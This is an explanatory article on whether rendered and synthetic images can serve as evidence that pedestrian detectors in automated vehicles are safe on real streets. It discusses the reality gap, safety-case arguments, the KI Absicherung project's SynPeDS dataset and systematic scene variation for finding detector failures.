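# Synthetic and simulated data as evidence for real-world perception safety

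## Synthetic test data and the claims it is used to support

Synthetic data are sensor data generated by a computer rather than recorded by a sensor. In automated driving, most are camera images. Carmakers, suppliers and research groups use these images to test whether a vehicle's software detects pedestrians, and some cite the results to argue that the vehicle will be safe around real people.

In a hypothetical case, a team builds a virtual town set at midnight, with people at the kerbs and on the crossings. Software renders the scenes, which means it computes each image from a 3D model of the scene, its lighting and a camera. The team runs a pedestrian detector, a trained model that finds pedestrians in sensor data, on several thousand of these images, and it finds every person in them. Someone now wants to claim that the detector will find real people at night.

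Even the result needs a definition before anyone can use it. A detector draws a box around each person it reports and gives the box a confidence score. Scoring software compares the boxes with the ground truth, the labels that the test takes as correct, by means of the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that the two boxes share / area that they cover together

Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, count a pedestrian as found when the IoU exceeds 0.5, and *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) uses practically the same limit. A pedestrian without a matching box is a miss. The miss rate is then the share of pedestrians present that the detector fails to report:

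miss rate = missed pedestrians / (found pedestrians + missed pedestrians)

A detector that finds 186 people and misses 14 has a miss rate of 7 percent. This rate depends on how confident the detector must be before a box counts as a detection. If the team lowers that threshold, misses fall and false detections increase, so a detector that reports people everywhere can have a miss rate near zero.

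Test results also depend on which pedestrians are counted. In CityPersons, a set of real street images, pedestrians are usually selected by visibility and height in pixels. Feifel and colleagues show that this selection leaves out some people standing directly in front of the car. They propose scoring clearly visible people within stopping distance separately. For a car at 30 km/h on a road with poor grip, they put that distance at 22 metres: 12 for braking, 4 travelled while the computer is processing, 4 from the rear axle to the front of the car and 2 in reserve.

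### From the rendered night to the road

Drawing a conclusion about real people takes two steps. The sampling step generalizes from the tested images to all the images the simulator could make of such nights. Clothes, poses, distances and street lamps combine in more ways than anyone can render, so several thousand images are only a sample. If the team chose the scenes at random, it can put a statistical limit on the failures it may have missed, but a hand-picked sample supports much less. In either case, the team can render more images.

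The transfer step infers real-world results from simulated ones. Rendering more images does not strengthen this inference, because all images from one simulator share that simulator's errors. The reality gap (also called the domain gap or sim-to-real gap) is the difference between what a test shows on synthetic data and what the same test would show in the real world. Synthetic images alone are not enough to measure it.

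*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) points out that visual realism does not prove that a perception system relies on the same evidence in real and synthetic scenes. The detector in the night case might pick out people by a crisp outline that the renderer gives every figure but that a real camera blurs in the dark. Real night footage does cause this sort of trouble. In *NightSteps* (2026), a dataset of pedestrians crossing after dark, the widely used detector YOLOv8 sometimes loses a person and then registers them as someone new.

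In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) treat every simulation as a simplification. They ask developers to identify where it differs from the real world and to demonstrate that these differences are not material to the safety of the system.

### Why projects use synthetic images

The most obvious reason to use synthetic test data is that some events are too dangerous to collect in the real world. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a young child crossing in front of a fast car, a case that matters for safety. Developers also simulate events that are rare. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, demonstrates its newest simulator with a vehicle driving towards the car in the wrong direction.

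Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, note that a developer would need hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show with statistical confidence that a system kills no more people than human drivers do. A change to the software can require new evidence. *GAIA-2* (2025), which presents a scene generator from the British developer Wayve, cites the expense of real data and the safety and repeatability of tests with generated scenes as reasons for generating them.

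A renderer also produces exact labels because it records which pixels belong to which figure, even when a parked van hides half of the figure and a human labeller would have to guess at the rest. Synthetic figures also protect privacy, since a figure from a 3D library depicts no real person, while street recordings contain the faces and number plates of people who never agreed to appear in a dataset. This advantage shrinks when the synthetic images themselves derive from street recordings, as some do. Finally, a simulator lets a team control the conditions of a test, for example by rendering one scene twenty times and changing only the light.

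Much of this also applies to training, but an image that is good enough for training can be too poor for a test. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) review both uses in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* and find that researchers have explored testing considerably less. They report that, in several training studies, making the synthetic images more varied improved results on real images more than making them more realistic did. Training on odd colours and implausible backgrounds can improve a detector, and real images can then be used to check whether it did. In a test, the model is fixed (it is the system under test) and the synthetic images are used to measure its behaviour, so an unrealistic image may give a wrong result.

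*UnrealEvent* (2026) shows how large the gap can be when synthetic data is used for training. It trained a detector on synthetic recordings from an event camera, a sensor that registers changes in brightness instead of taking whole pictures. On real traffic recordings, the detector missed roughly 90 percent of the pedestrians and 87 percent of the vehicles. Further training on real data helped much more with vehicles than with pedestrians, probably because the synthetic scenes contained six vehicle models but only one human figure, always with the same default appearance. The researchers found the detector's failure by testing it on real recordings, and a test on more images from the same generator could not have measured it.

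Hawkins and colleagues ask for separate data for development, the developers' own tests and final verification, with the verification data hidden from the developers. This precaution is less effective if one simulator supplies both the training and verification images, because the detector may have learned quirks of the simulator that also appear in the verification images.

### Four ways of making them

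Rendering starts from 3D models of streets, cars and people, supplied by designers or asset libraries. Software places the models in a scene, sets the lighting and camera, and computes the colour of every pixel. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that runs on a game engine, works this way. A test team can control almost everything in the scene, but only with the models it has, so a team with one human figure can run tests only with that figure.

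A second way is to translate a label map, which assigns each pixel a class such as road, sky or person, into an image. A network trained on pairs of label maps and photographs can turn a new label map into an image that resembles a photograph, so the engineer can choose the layout and leave the appearance to the network. Related networks such as CycleGAN start from a rendered image and make it resemble real ones. *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025) warns that, without further constraints, translation of this kind may remove a pedestrian or shift a lane boundary. If a pedestrian is removed, the label still marks a person where the image shows none, and the scoring software wrongly counts a miss against the detector.

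Diffusion models create an image by starting with random noise and refining it in repeated steps. Text, 3D boxes or a scene layout can guide the process, as *X-Scene* (2025) describes. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) was an early use of these models in testing, and changed the surroundings in images from a simple simulator. The researchers kept 52 kinds of surroundings after discarding those that would have changed the correct driving action. Developers have since moved from editing images to generating whole drives. Waymo's simulator can follow a real event and then continue it with generated camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser light). Wayve promotes its newer model, GAIA-3, specifically for evaluation, and says early simulated tests closely mirrored real driving results, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

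Finally, reconstruction software fits a 3D representation to images from a recorded drive. The representation is either a neural radiance field (a network that returns colour and density for any point in space) or a cloud of small coloured blobs (a technique called Gaussian splatting). The software can then show the same street from a slightly different position, or with the traffic rearranged. The images look real because they come from real ones, but *I2V-GS* (2025) notes that such methods work only for views close to the recorded ones. Some newer systems add a diffusion model to produce views farther away.

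The four ways can be combined freely. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) uses generative methods to vary the surfaces of 3D figures. *NeuralSRender* (2026) passes CARLA renderings through a video diffusion model. On real street images, a detector trained on the converted videos reached an average precision of 40.6 at an IoU of 0.5, compared with 35.1 after training on the raw renderings. Average precision falls with missed objects and false detections. For a second model, which assigns a class to every pixel, the mean IoU over all classes (mIoU) rose from 32.4 to 40.8 percent. Both results concern training, and the experiment did not examine whether the converted videos would also make a more accurate test.

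### False confidence and false alarms

A reality gap can mislead a team in two directions, for which Lambertenghi and colleagues have convenient names. False confidence arises when the simulator is kinder than the road, so that failures which occur in reality never show up in the test. In the night case the virtual street lamps might light every coat evenly, while on a real street a person in dark clothes disappears between two lamps. A false alarm is a failure in the simulator that does not recur in reality. The renderer might give wet asphalt a glare that no real road has, the detector misses someone in it, and engineers spend weeks on a defect of the simulator. (The term refers to the test. A detector that reports a person where there is none commits a different error, a false positive.)

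A false alarm wastes work, but somebody can take the failed image and look for a real scene like it. False confidence is more dangerous for people on the road, and it produces no failed image to investigate. One simulator can produce both errors in different scenes. If the errors balance, the rendered test and a real one will give the same miss rate even though the detector misses different people in each.

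### How a test result enters a safety case

Test results become safety evidence when they are used in a safety case, which Hawkins and colleagues, following common usage, define as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. For an automated vehicle, much of that environment is the operational design domain (ODD), the stated roads, weather, light and traffic in which its makers intend the system to work. ISO (2023) has published a standard for writing an ODD down. The definition in *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, mentions limits on the time of day. A detector that works only by day can still have a sound safety case if the ODD excludes night.

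Many authors draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a kind of diagram that breaks a claim into smaller claims and ends in evidence. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from an English association of safety engineers, fixes the symbols. Claims appear as goals, a strategy explains how smaller goals support a larger one, and a solution points to an item of evidence. For the rendered night a small argument could look like this:

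| GSN element | Content in the night example |
|---|---|
| Top goal | The detector finds pedestrians at night within the ODD. |
| Context | The ODD consists of lit town streets in dry weather, at up to 30 km/h. |
| Strategy | Argument from rendered scenes to real streets |
| Simulator goal | The detector finds pedestrians in rendered night scenes of this ODD. |
| Solution for the simulator goal | Report of the rendered night test |
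| Transfer goal | Results from the rendered scenes hold on real streets. |

The sampling step lies between the test report and the simulator goal. The transfer step has its own goal, but the table gives no evidence for it. An author could supply a comparison with real images as a solution, put a hollow diamond under the goal to mark it as undeveloped, or turn the goal into an assumption, which in GSN is an intentionally unsubstantiated statement. If it becomes an assumption, everything that depends on it holds only if the assumption does. SCSC states that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. Projects have handled this step differently. The German project KI Absicherung built its safety argument on rendered pedestrians, while SMIRK, a demonstration system for emergency braking, confined its safety case to a simulator.

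### Five kinds of claim

The top goal in the table is only one of the claims a team might want to make after a synthetic test. Five kinds of claim recur in work on perception safety.

1. Weakness claim: the detector has a particular weakness. It misses, say, people who crouch beside parked cars. Hofmeijer and colleagues count the search for such failures, especially in situations too rare for real test sets, among the uses of synthetic test data.

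2. Factor claim: a certain factor in the scene raises the number of misses. The team renders the same street with brighter and dimmer lamps, holds everything else constant and attributes the change in the miss rate to the light.

3. Coverage claim: the team has tested the conditions on a stated list. Such lists grow quickly. Hawkins and colleagues work through an example with 43 kinds of road sign, 7 times of day, 7 kinds of weather and 8 degrees of occlusion, which already makes 16,856 combinations. The claim describes the test and leaves open how well the detector did in it.

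4. Version claim: a new version of the detector is no worse than the old one. Both versions have to face the same scenes. Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety*, a developer's case for combining real vehicles with simulated traffic, complains that staged tests on a closed course are hard to repeat precisely enough to compare software releases.

5. Rate claim: the real miss rate lies below a limit, for instance one in a thousand pedestrians within 22 metres of the car at night. Safety requirements often take a numerical form of this kind; one example in Hawkins and colleagues demands that a component identify the presence of any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Whoever concludes from the rendered night that the detector will find real people is making a rate claim, with a limit close to zero.

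## How the KI Absicherung project built its safety argument on rendered pedestrians

KI Absicherung, roughly "AI assurance", was a German research project that ran from July 2019 to June 2022. Volkswagen led it, and Fraunhofer IAIS, a public research institute for AI and data analysis, was deputy leader and coordinated the science. Its members wanted to work out how a manufacturer can show that an AI component of an automated car is safe, and they used pedestrian detection as their example. *Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI* (Blank, Hüger and colleagues, 2022) describes the intended outcome as a method the industry could agree on.

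The project had a budget of 41 million euros, 19.2 million of it from the German economics ministry, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*. Fraunhofer IAIS lists 24 partners: four carmakers (Volkswagen, Audi, BMW and Opel), five suppliers, seven technology companies and eight research institutions. *AI assurance*, from Fraunhofer IKS, another institute in the project, and Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* both give 28. The higher figure probably includes external partners, since the project description *KI Absicherung* lists 24 project partners and 4 external ones. One of the external partners, BIT Technology Solutions, rendered pedestrians for the project.

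Gimm and Schicktanz (2022), in *KI Absicherung*, the final report of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), state that the project also wanted a prototype dataset for judging whether synthetic data can replace real data. The transfer from rendered to real images was therefore an open question at the start, and the project had to build its example argument on rendered images before anyone had answered it.

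### From a street junction to a safety argument

The process begins with a description of where the function will operate. One team defined the setting, pedestrians at urban junctions, and listed what might affect detection there, such as weather, light, objects and other road users. It arranged these in an ontology, a structured vocabulary of things and their properties. The supplier Valeo's final report, *Schlussbericht KI-Absicherung* (Nagel, 2022), documents one such setting, the junction of Stöhrstraße and Bürgermeister-Mertel-Straße.

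Another team wrote the safety goals. One example, from Gimm and Schicktanz, is that the function detects every relevant pedestrian early enough for the car to swerve or brake. Someone then has to define which pedestrians are relevant. Fraunhofer suggests that a team might include people who are between 50 and 250 centimetres tall, 3 to 50 metres from the vehicle and less than half hidden. Limits like these go into a safety contract, which states the detector's guarantees and the assumptions about its surroundings that they depend on. A contract with these limits would not cover a child 60 percent hidden behind a parked car.

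The detector is one part of a larger system. *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving* (Hüger, 2021) presents an architecture in which software prepares the camera image, a neural network detects pedestrians, and further software processes the output and checks whether it is plausible, while a monitor runs alongside. If the network misses a person in one image, another part of the system may still catch the error. The project concentrated on detection in single images, so its results are of little help in estimating how often the whole car would miss someone.

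Teams then had to request the images they needed. Requests went through the group responsible for corner cases, which are situations in which a detector fails although one could expect it to succeed. This group merged and ranked the requests and passed them to the group that generated the data. At this stage, DLR also searched recorded movements of real road users for critical encounters, and its results include a synthetic recreation of the most critical scene. The recordings could make the movements in a scene more realistic, but they didn't affect how a rendered coat looks to a camera.

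BIT Technology Solutions and Mackevision, a visual effects company that later became Accenture Song Content, produced the images. Other members used them to train several kinds of network. According to Hüger's overview, Opel worked on two-dimensional bounding boxes, BMW on three-dimensional ones, Intel on assigning a class to every pixel, ZF on separating individual people, and Heidelberg University on estimating body poses. Gimm and Schicktanz report that the project developed its basic detectors mainly with the synthetic data. Nagel also shows detections by Valeo's networks on real street recordings from the KITTI dataset.

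To test the trained networks, the project had to connect machine learning with safety engineering. It did so through "safety concerns", which Hüger defines as underlying issues of neural-network perception that may harm the safety of a system. Some involve the network itself, such as high confidence in a wrong answer, while others involve the data or the metrics. For each concern, the teams looked for a way to measure it and methods to reduce it. One method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs many randomly altered versions of a network on the same image and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. By September 2021 the project was developing and evaluating about 80 such mechanisms.

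The results finally went into an argument in Goal Structuring Notation. Safety engineers began with hazards, derived safety goals and requirements from them, and traced the requirements down to the concerns and to the evidence that the teams had reduced those concerns. *An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation for AI-Based Perception Functions* (Mock, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) calls this a risk-based approach with an evidence-based argument.

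Although each step was meant to supply the next, the project had only 36 months and ran most of its work in parallel. According to the milestones in Nagel, the rendering pipeline was due to be in full operation after 9 months, and the first derivation of safety requirements for the AI function after 24. The project therefore had to order the first images before completing the requirements they would later support, and the renderers had to add missing features in later deliveries.

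### Evidence workstreams

The project organised "evidence workstreams" to bring researchers and safety engineers together. Researchers who make a detector more robust usually report a better benchmark score, but safety engineers need to know which hazard the improvement addresses and under what conditions it holds. For each method, Hüger shows a method developer working with a "safety buddy" and a "test buddy" to produce a metric, a test strategy and a "mini-GSN", a small argument for that one method.

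The group first picked a promising method from a catalogue. The tester designed a test of how well it worked, and the developer and the safety engineer agreed on a safety-relevant metric. A data engineer checked whether the available images allowed a statistically meaningful result. If the method passed, the safety engineer could use the result as evidence in the larger argument. If it failed, the group could combine it with another method or go back to the catalogue.

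Hüger gives brittleness as an example, the tendency of a network to fail when something slightly disturbs the image. The parts of the argument fit together like this:

| Part | Content in the brittleness example |
|---|---|
| Safety concern | Disturbances in the image can make the network fail. |
| Requirement | The network performs adequately under reasonable disturbances, which the team derives from the ODD, the sensor specifications and an analysis of the data. |
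| Metric | Performance on disturbed images |
| Method | AugMix, which trains the network on mixtures of altered versions of each image |
| Evidence | A measured improvement in the metric |

This format lets a reviewer check what problem each method addresses and whether the test was suitable, which is difficult when a project presents only a list of techniques and scores. It also makes gaps easier to spot, because a requirement without evidence remains visible in the diagram.

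The weak point is the test data. In the AugMix example, the team evaluated the network on 14 kinds of image corruption not used in its training. These corruptions are computed imitations of noise, blur and similar effects. A good result shows that the network tolerates these imitations, but an engineer still has to argue that rain on a real lens has a comparable effect. When the underlying images are also rendered, the engineer also has to argue that the result holds for real people.

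Adding workstreams does not solve this, because an error in the renderer can affect every test that uses its images. Such shared errors also complicate any calculation of overall confidence. Nagel reports a trial of Dempster-Shafer theory on a simplified argument for robustness. The theory is a mathematical framework that combines evidence and allows for ignorance. Its standard combination rule assumes independent sources, so it would overstate the confidence justified by several tests that use the same renderer.

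### The SynPeDS dataset

The project's images became the Synthetic Pedestrian Dataset (SynPeDS), which Stauner, Blank and colleagues created to support safety analysis and described in *SynPeDS* (2022). The dataset contains more than 200,000 frames from two separate rendering pipelines. Hagn, one of the paper's co-authors, reprints it in full in a dissertation, *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving* (2024).

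One pipeline uses the game engine Unreal Engine 4, which generates images quickly and offers many visual effects but needs carefully optimised 3D models. The other uses Cycles, Blender's physically based renderer, which follows the paths of light through the scene. It is slower but renders shadows, reflections and indirect light more accurately. Stauner and colleagues chose Cycles for the second pipeline because nobody knew how realistic images have to be for training and validating a pedestrian detector, and they wanted at least one pipeline in which inaccurate lighting would not add to the uncertainty. They did not use generative networks because a safety analysis needs close control over what is in each scene.

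Each frame measures 1920 by 1280 pixels and shows the view from a front camera with a 60-degree horizontal field of view. Some frames come with simulated lidar data modelled on a commercial sensor, the Velodyne HDL-64E. All frames have class labels for each pixel, labels for individual objects, and two- and three-dimensional bounding boxes. Some also have labels for body parts or joint positions.

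The labels include people completely hidden behind other objects. This is useful for studying occlusion, but a tester has to decide whether to count these people in the miss rate. Distance raises a similar problem. Hagn compares an early part of SynPeDS with Cityscapes, a widely used set of real street images, and finds far more pedestrians at around 50 metres in the rendered data. Hagn suggests that human annotators have trouble drawing boxes around very small figures, while the renderer labels everyone. A miss rate on the rendered images may therefore look worse only because the labels include more distant people. A fair comparison would apply the same limits on size and visibility to both datasets.

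The most distinctive feature is the information about each pedestrian. Five identifiers link a person in an image to the frame, the individual instance, the 3D figure, the recorded motion and the sensor. More than 50 further entries describe the person and the surroundings, including body orientation, contrast with the background, the share of the body hidden, the type of object hiding it, the number of visible joints, the direction of the sun and the wetness of the road. A simple measure of pose is the difference in height between shoulders and toes, which is small for someone lying down. Each person's position on a map of the scene helps to judge whether an automatic braking system would need to react.

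The producers delivered the data in tranches and added features as users asked for them:

| Tranche | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Preparation for large-scale production |
| 4 | Changes from frame to frame, identifiers for the 3D figures, body-part labels, adjustable sun |
| 5 | Sensor noise, clouds, labels for poses, information on occlusion |
| 6 | Wet surfaces, sun glare, unusual objects, varied camera settings |
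| 7 | More detailed camera and lidar models, fog, darkening towards the image edges |
| 8 | Night scenes with artificial light |
| 9 | Special requests concerning contrast or materials |

The published version omits some of this material, including physically based images from tranche 7. Night scenes appear only as individual sequences in the last two tranches, so the dataset supports a claim about detection at night much less strongly than its total size suggests.

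The number of human figures grew from 13 to 89, or to 52 not counting changes of clothing. To give these figures natural postures, the project recorded the movements of real people with motion sensors. Stauner and colleagues grouped the resulting poses and compared them with PedX, a real dataset with pose labels. SynPeDS had more variety overall and included people lying, crawling and sitting, poses the researchers did not find in PedX. PedX had more variety in arm movements, which shows that even a dataset made for rare cases can lack some ordinary variation.

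### Scenarios for systematic tests

Part of SynPeDS follows the tests of Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars. Euro NCAP's emergency braking tests reflect accident statistics and apply to whole vehicles. The project adapted five situations to single images: a pedestrian crosses between two cars, crosses a four-lane road behind a car, crosses with a cyclist, or crosses while a car turns left or right.

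For the crossing between two parked cars, the team varied 13 properties, including the position of the camera car, the pedestrian's figure, pose, position and rotation, the types and colours of the parked cars, and the direction and height of the sun. Rendering every combination would be impractical, because even five values per property would give 5^13, or about 1.2 billion, images.

The team instead used a three-wise test plan, which includes every permitted combination of values for every set of three properties at least once. The 13 properties form 286 such sets, and each frame covers one combination for every set, which keeps the number of frames manageable. The plan came to more than 16,000 frames.

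This supports a fairly strong coverage claim, because a reviewer can check the list of values and the combinations. But the plan guarantees coverage only for combinations of up to three properties. A detector might fail only when a crouching person in a dark coat is beside a black car with the sun low behind them, and the plan need not include all four conditions together. It also covers only the values that the team selected, so a person carrying a large umbrella remains untested if no figure in the library has one.

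Stauner and colleagues present SynPeDS as a tool for studying coverage and the distribution of data, and state that they do not claim it is complete or free of bias. A safety argument therefore cannot treat the dataset's size as evidence that it represents the ODD.

### Detectors that saw only rendered streets

The clearest case of training and testing on rendered images involves two networks that Hagn describes. SSD is a 2016 detector that draws boxes around objects, and DeepLabV3+ is a 2018 model that assigns a class to every pixel. Both were pretrained on ordinary photographs, then trained for their task on tranche 3 of SynPeDS. The researchers tested them on newly rendered scenes in which a person stood on the road with outstretched arms, partly behind various objects.

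Both networks detected the person, but SSD's boxes left out the arms, and DeepLabV3+ labelled the road under the person as pavement. Hagn traces the second error to the training data. The pedestrians in tranche 3 stood on the pavements and none on the road, so DeepLabV3+ had apparently learned to label the ground beneath a person as pavement.

The new scenes exposed this habit because they contained a situation missing from the training data. Rendering more images with the same placement of pedestrians could not have exposed it. The finding supports the claim that these two networks have this weakness. It is also reasonable to suspect the same weakness on real images, since the proposed cause is where people stood and has little to do with how the renderer drew them, but only real images of people on the road could confirm it.

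SSD also served as the main detector in the project's experiments with the 16,000 Euro NCAP-like frames. Stauner and colleagues report that contrast with the background affected detection, and that the visible part of the body mattered greatly. They used such findings to improve SSD step by step. Since the project developed its detectors mainly on synthetic data, this work too relied largely on rendered images. The dataset also includes about 4,000 training images and two test sets with about 5,300 images for studying the effect of pose in isolation, which makes a fully synthetic experiment easy to repeat.

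These experiments are well suited to factor claims because the team knows the contrast and pose of every figure and can hold other properties constant. In street recordings, a distant person is often also small, dark and partly hidden. The experiments can also support a version claim if both versions are tested on the same scenes and the developers have not tuned the new one to them. If the developers repeatedly use the test frames to choose improvements, a rising score may partly reflect overfitting to those frames.

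SynPeDS reserves some 3D figures for testing, so a detector can be evaluated on figures that were not in its training data. This guards against memorising individual figures, but not against reliance on quirks of the renderer, which the new figures share. A claim about how often the detector fails on real streets therefore needs further evidence.

### What the comparisons with real datasets measured

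Stauner and colleagues compared SynPeDS with real images, mostly to measure how well it works as training data. They trained DeepLabV3+ on tranches 1 to 7 and tested it on five real datasets. On Cityscapes, the IoU for people reached 73.3 percent, compared with 78.5 percent for the same kind of model trained on Cityscapes itself. The gap was wider on three of the other four datasets. On BDD100K, a large collection of American driving videos, the scores were 36.0 and 46.7 percent.

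Adding more human figures to the training data seemed to help. The score for people on Cityscapes was 40.8 percent with 13 figures and rose to 73.3 percent as further tranches brought the number to 89. Each tranche also added frames and new visual effects, so the figures may not account for the whole improvement. However, the poor results of *UnrealEvent*, which has a single human figure, are consistent with the idea that more figures help.

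For a safety test, it is more informative to go in the opposite direction and check whether a model trained on real images gets the same result on a rendered test as on a real one. In the paper, the model trained on Cityscapes scored 71.8 percent for people on SynPeDS. On the real datasets from other sources, it scored 71.8 percent on Indian roads, 65.0 percent on Mapillary Vistas, 46.7 percent on BDD100K and 45.8 percent on Audi's A2D2.

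The rendered score lies within the range of the real ones, but this is little reassurance because the range is so wide that almost any score would have looked plausible. The SynPeDS score would have predicted the model's score on the Indian dataset almost exactly, but would have overestimated its score on A2D2 by 26 percentage points. The scenes, cameras and people differ between all these datasets, so the figures cannot show how much of any difference comes from rendering.

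### The place of the reality gap in the argument

Neither Schwalbe's list of the project's safety concerns nor Hüger's overview of the safety argument has a separate entry for the reality gap, the difference between rendered and real images. Schwalbe (2023) gives the list in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, a talk that takes the project as its background. The concerns about data are poor labels, insufficient separation of training and test data, unrepresentative data, an inadequate ODD specification, changes in the data over time, and unknown behaviour in rare critical situations.

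Representativity comes closest, but the word covers two requirements. The first is that the test contains the right situations, such as enough children, dark coats and wet roads. This can be checked by comparing the metadata in SynPeDS with a description of the ODD. The second is that the detector reacts to each situation as it would to its real counterpart. Metadata cannot establish this, because the comparison needs real images. If an argument contains only the claim that "the test data are representative", it can satisfy the first requirement while the second goes unnoticed.

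The gap between rendered and real pedestrians enters the argument indirectly. Schwalbe requires any evidence about performance to rest on representative test data, suitable metrics, statistical significance and valid assumptions about the environment. Nagel documents a reusable GSN pattern for arguing that a dataset is representative. A safety engineer could add a sub-claim to this pattern that results on rendered people hold for real ones, and attach a comparison as evidence. Without this sub-claim, the argument assumes that the results transfer.

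Two of the project's groups also had tasks related to the problem. One studied whether a detector and its safety evidence carry over when the sensor changes. The other developed a way to compare datasets of different quality. Nagel describes Valeo's task in the second group as adapting networks between quality levels of synthetic data. This can show how sensitive a detector is to rendering quality, but it does not measure how much the best rendering differs from a photograph. That difference may be larger than the difference between two renderers.

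Stauner and colleagues treat further work on reducing the gap as outside their paper's scope and refer to separate research on simulating camera effects. They consider synthetic data "only complementary to real data" for developing perception in automated vehicles. Hagn is more confident, writing that with improved synthetic data the gap no longer significantly influences validation. The comparisons in the SynPeDS paper do not support a claim that strong, because they mainly concern training and the few relevant scores vary too much between real datasets. A safety case would do better to follow the more cautious position of Stauner and colleagues until a comparison on matching scenes justifies more confidence.

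### What remained open in 2022

The final reports do not present a finished safety case. Gimm and Schicktanz say that the team responsible for the argument did not claim to provide a complete proof of safety for any specific pedestrian detector. The team assumed that an AI function is difficult to defend as safe without additional measures in the system. According to Nagel, one of the project's aims was to make the remaining risk easier to determine or estimate, which is more modest than showing that the risk is acceptable.

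This limits what another manufacturer can take from the project. The structure of the argument, the workstreams and the test plans can carry over to a new detector, but the evidence cannot, because it applies only to particular networks and images. The manufacturer would also have to supply the missing comparison with its own camera, on roads within its own ODD.

The project only partly answered whether synthetic data can replace real data. SynPeDS showed that rendered images allow detailed analyses that are difficult with real recordings, and that a model trained on them can find people in real photographs. It remained unknown how closely a miss rate on SynPeDS predicts a miss rate on the street.

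The members also wanted their method to influence standards, and one work package covered contact with the relevant committees. In June 2022 Fraunhofer IAIS announced a plan to contribute the results to ASAM, an association for automotive standards, and to the committee for ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles. The announcement does not identify any provision that the committee adopted from the project.

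## Varying rendered scenes to find where a detector fails

Suppose a detector misses a child in front of the car at sunset. In a rendered scene, an engineer can move the sun to its noon position, leave everything else as it was and run the detector again. If it now finds the child, the light made the difference, at least in that scene. A real recording doesn't allow this test, because nobody can film the same moment again with the sun higher in the sky.

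Korbinian Hagn gives a similar example to explain a method developed with Oliver Grau and Qutub Syed Sha at Intel as part of KI Absicherung. Their software, VALERIE, builds street scenes, varies them according to a plan and scores a detector on the resulting images. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) applies the same idea to detectors for aerial pictures, using generated images to change one attribute at a time.

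### From a validation goal to a second round of images

The engineer starts with a validation goal, for example to find out how much of a pedestrian a parked car can hide before the detector fails. The goal determines which properties of the scene to vary. Each property becomes a parameter with a lower and an upper limit, and together the parameters form the validation parameter space. A point in this space is one complete scene:

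x = (position of the person, hour of the day, camera noise, ...)

The detector's score depends on x, and the test looks for regions of the space where the score drops.

The software can then choose points on a grid. In one of the group's examples, a person's position varies from 1.5 to 5.5 metres along one axis and from 4 to 5 metres along the other, in one-metre steps, which gives five times two, or ten, scenes. For spaces too large for such a grid, VALERIE can draw values at random.

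For each point, a scene generator lays out the street and places buildings, cars and people. A second component sets the details being varied, such as the sun, and Blender's Cycles renderer computes the image. A simulated camera then adds noise, blur and colour fringes and adjusts the exposure. In the group's first large experiment, rendering took about six minutes per image. Rendering all 29,700 images on one machine would have taken about 124 days, so the group used several in parallel.

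The detector processes the images, and the software scores its output against the renderer's labels. If the detector misses someone, VALERIE can render the same scene in different light to test whether the miss persists. The engineer then examines the failures and the settings that produced them.

Returning to earlier failures makes the search efficient, but it also fills the test set with difficult images. The search can therefore show that a detector has a weakness, but it can't be used to estimate how often the detector fails overall.

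### What the first experiments found

Syed Sha, Grau and Hagn published their first large experiment in 2020, and Hagn's dissertation reprints it. Each image contained one pedestrian, dressed in black or in a yellow shirt. The researchers moved the pedestrian along and across a street, turned them in 45-degree steps, changed the position of the sun and rendered the scene from three camera angles.

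They tested two models from before 2020, DeepLabV3+ and Detectron2, both trained on Cityscapes to assign a class to every pixel. The score was the share of the pedestrian's pixels that a model labelled correctly. Both models scored about 95 percent on real Cityscapes images. On the rendered images, DeepLabV3+ averaged 89 percent for the person in black and 79 percent for the one in yellow. Detectron2 instead scored higher on the person in yellow, averaging 92 percent, compared with 87 percent for the one in black.

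Both scores fell as objects hid more of the person. DeepLabV3+ began to decline at about 15 percent occlusion and Detectron2 at about 35 percent. But only 14 percent of the images showed a person more than 5 percent hidden, so the curves are based on much less data at high occlusion. DeepLabV3+ also declined with distance, while Detectron2 remained stable up to 35 metres and then improved, for reasons the experiment does not establish.

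Varying the time of day produced no clear result. Changing one parameter in a simulator can change several things in the image. Here, moving the sun changed the brightness and also moved the shadows of buildings and people. The researchers concluded that they would have to measure the light at the relevant point in the scene.

Changing the clothing material had a surprisingly large effect. In one pair of images of the person in black, Detectron2's score fell from 97.85 percent with shiny material to 56.97 percent with matte material, while DeepLabV3+ lost only about two points. Detectron2's score hardly changed for a pair with bright clothing. These are single examples that the researchers picked out as unusual, but they show that a property few people would think to test can greatly affect a detector's score.

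In a later experiment on sensor noise, Hagn added increasing amounts of random noise to the input of three DeepLabV3+ models, one trained on Cityscapes, one on Audi's A2D2 and one on VALERIE images. The A2D2 model got worse from the start. The other two improved at first and declined only at higher noise levels, probably because their training images contained similar noise. Because the same factor can help one model and harm another, a claim about its effect has to name the model tested.

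Hagn also compared where pedestrians appear in the images, by distance and horizontal angle. In Cityscapes they are spread fairly evenly, with slightly more on the right because oncoming cars hide some of those on the left. The early SynPeDS images have pedestrians only on the pavements. VALERIE's distribution is closer to that of Cityscapes, although it too has many more people at around 50 metres.

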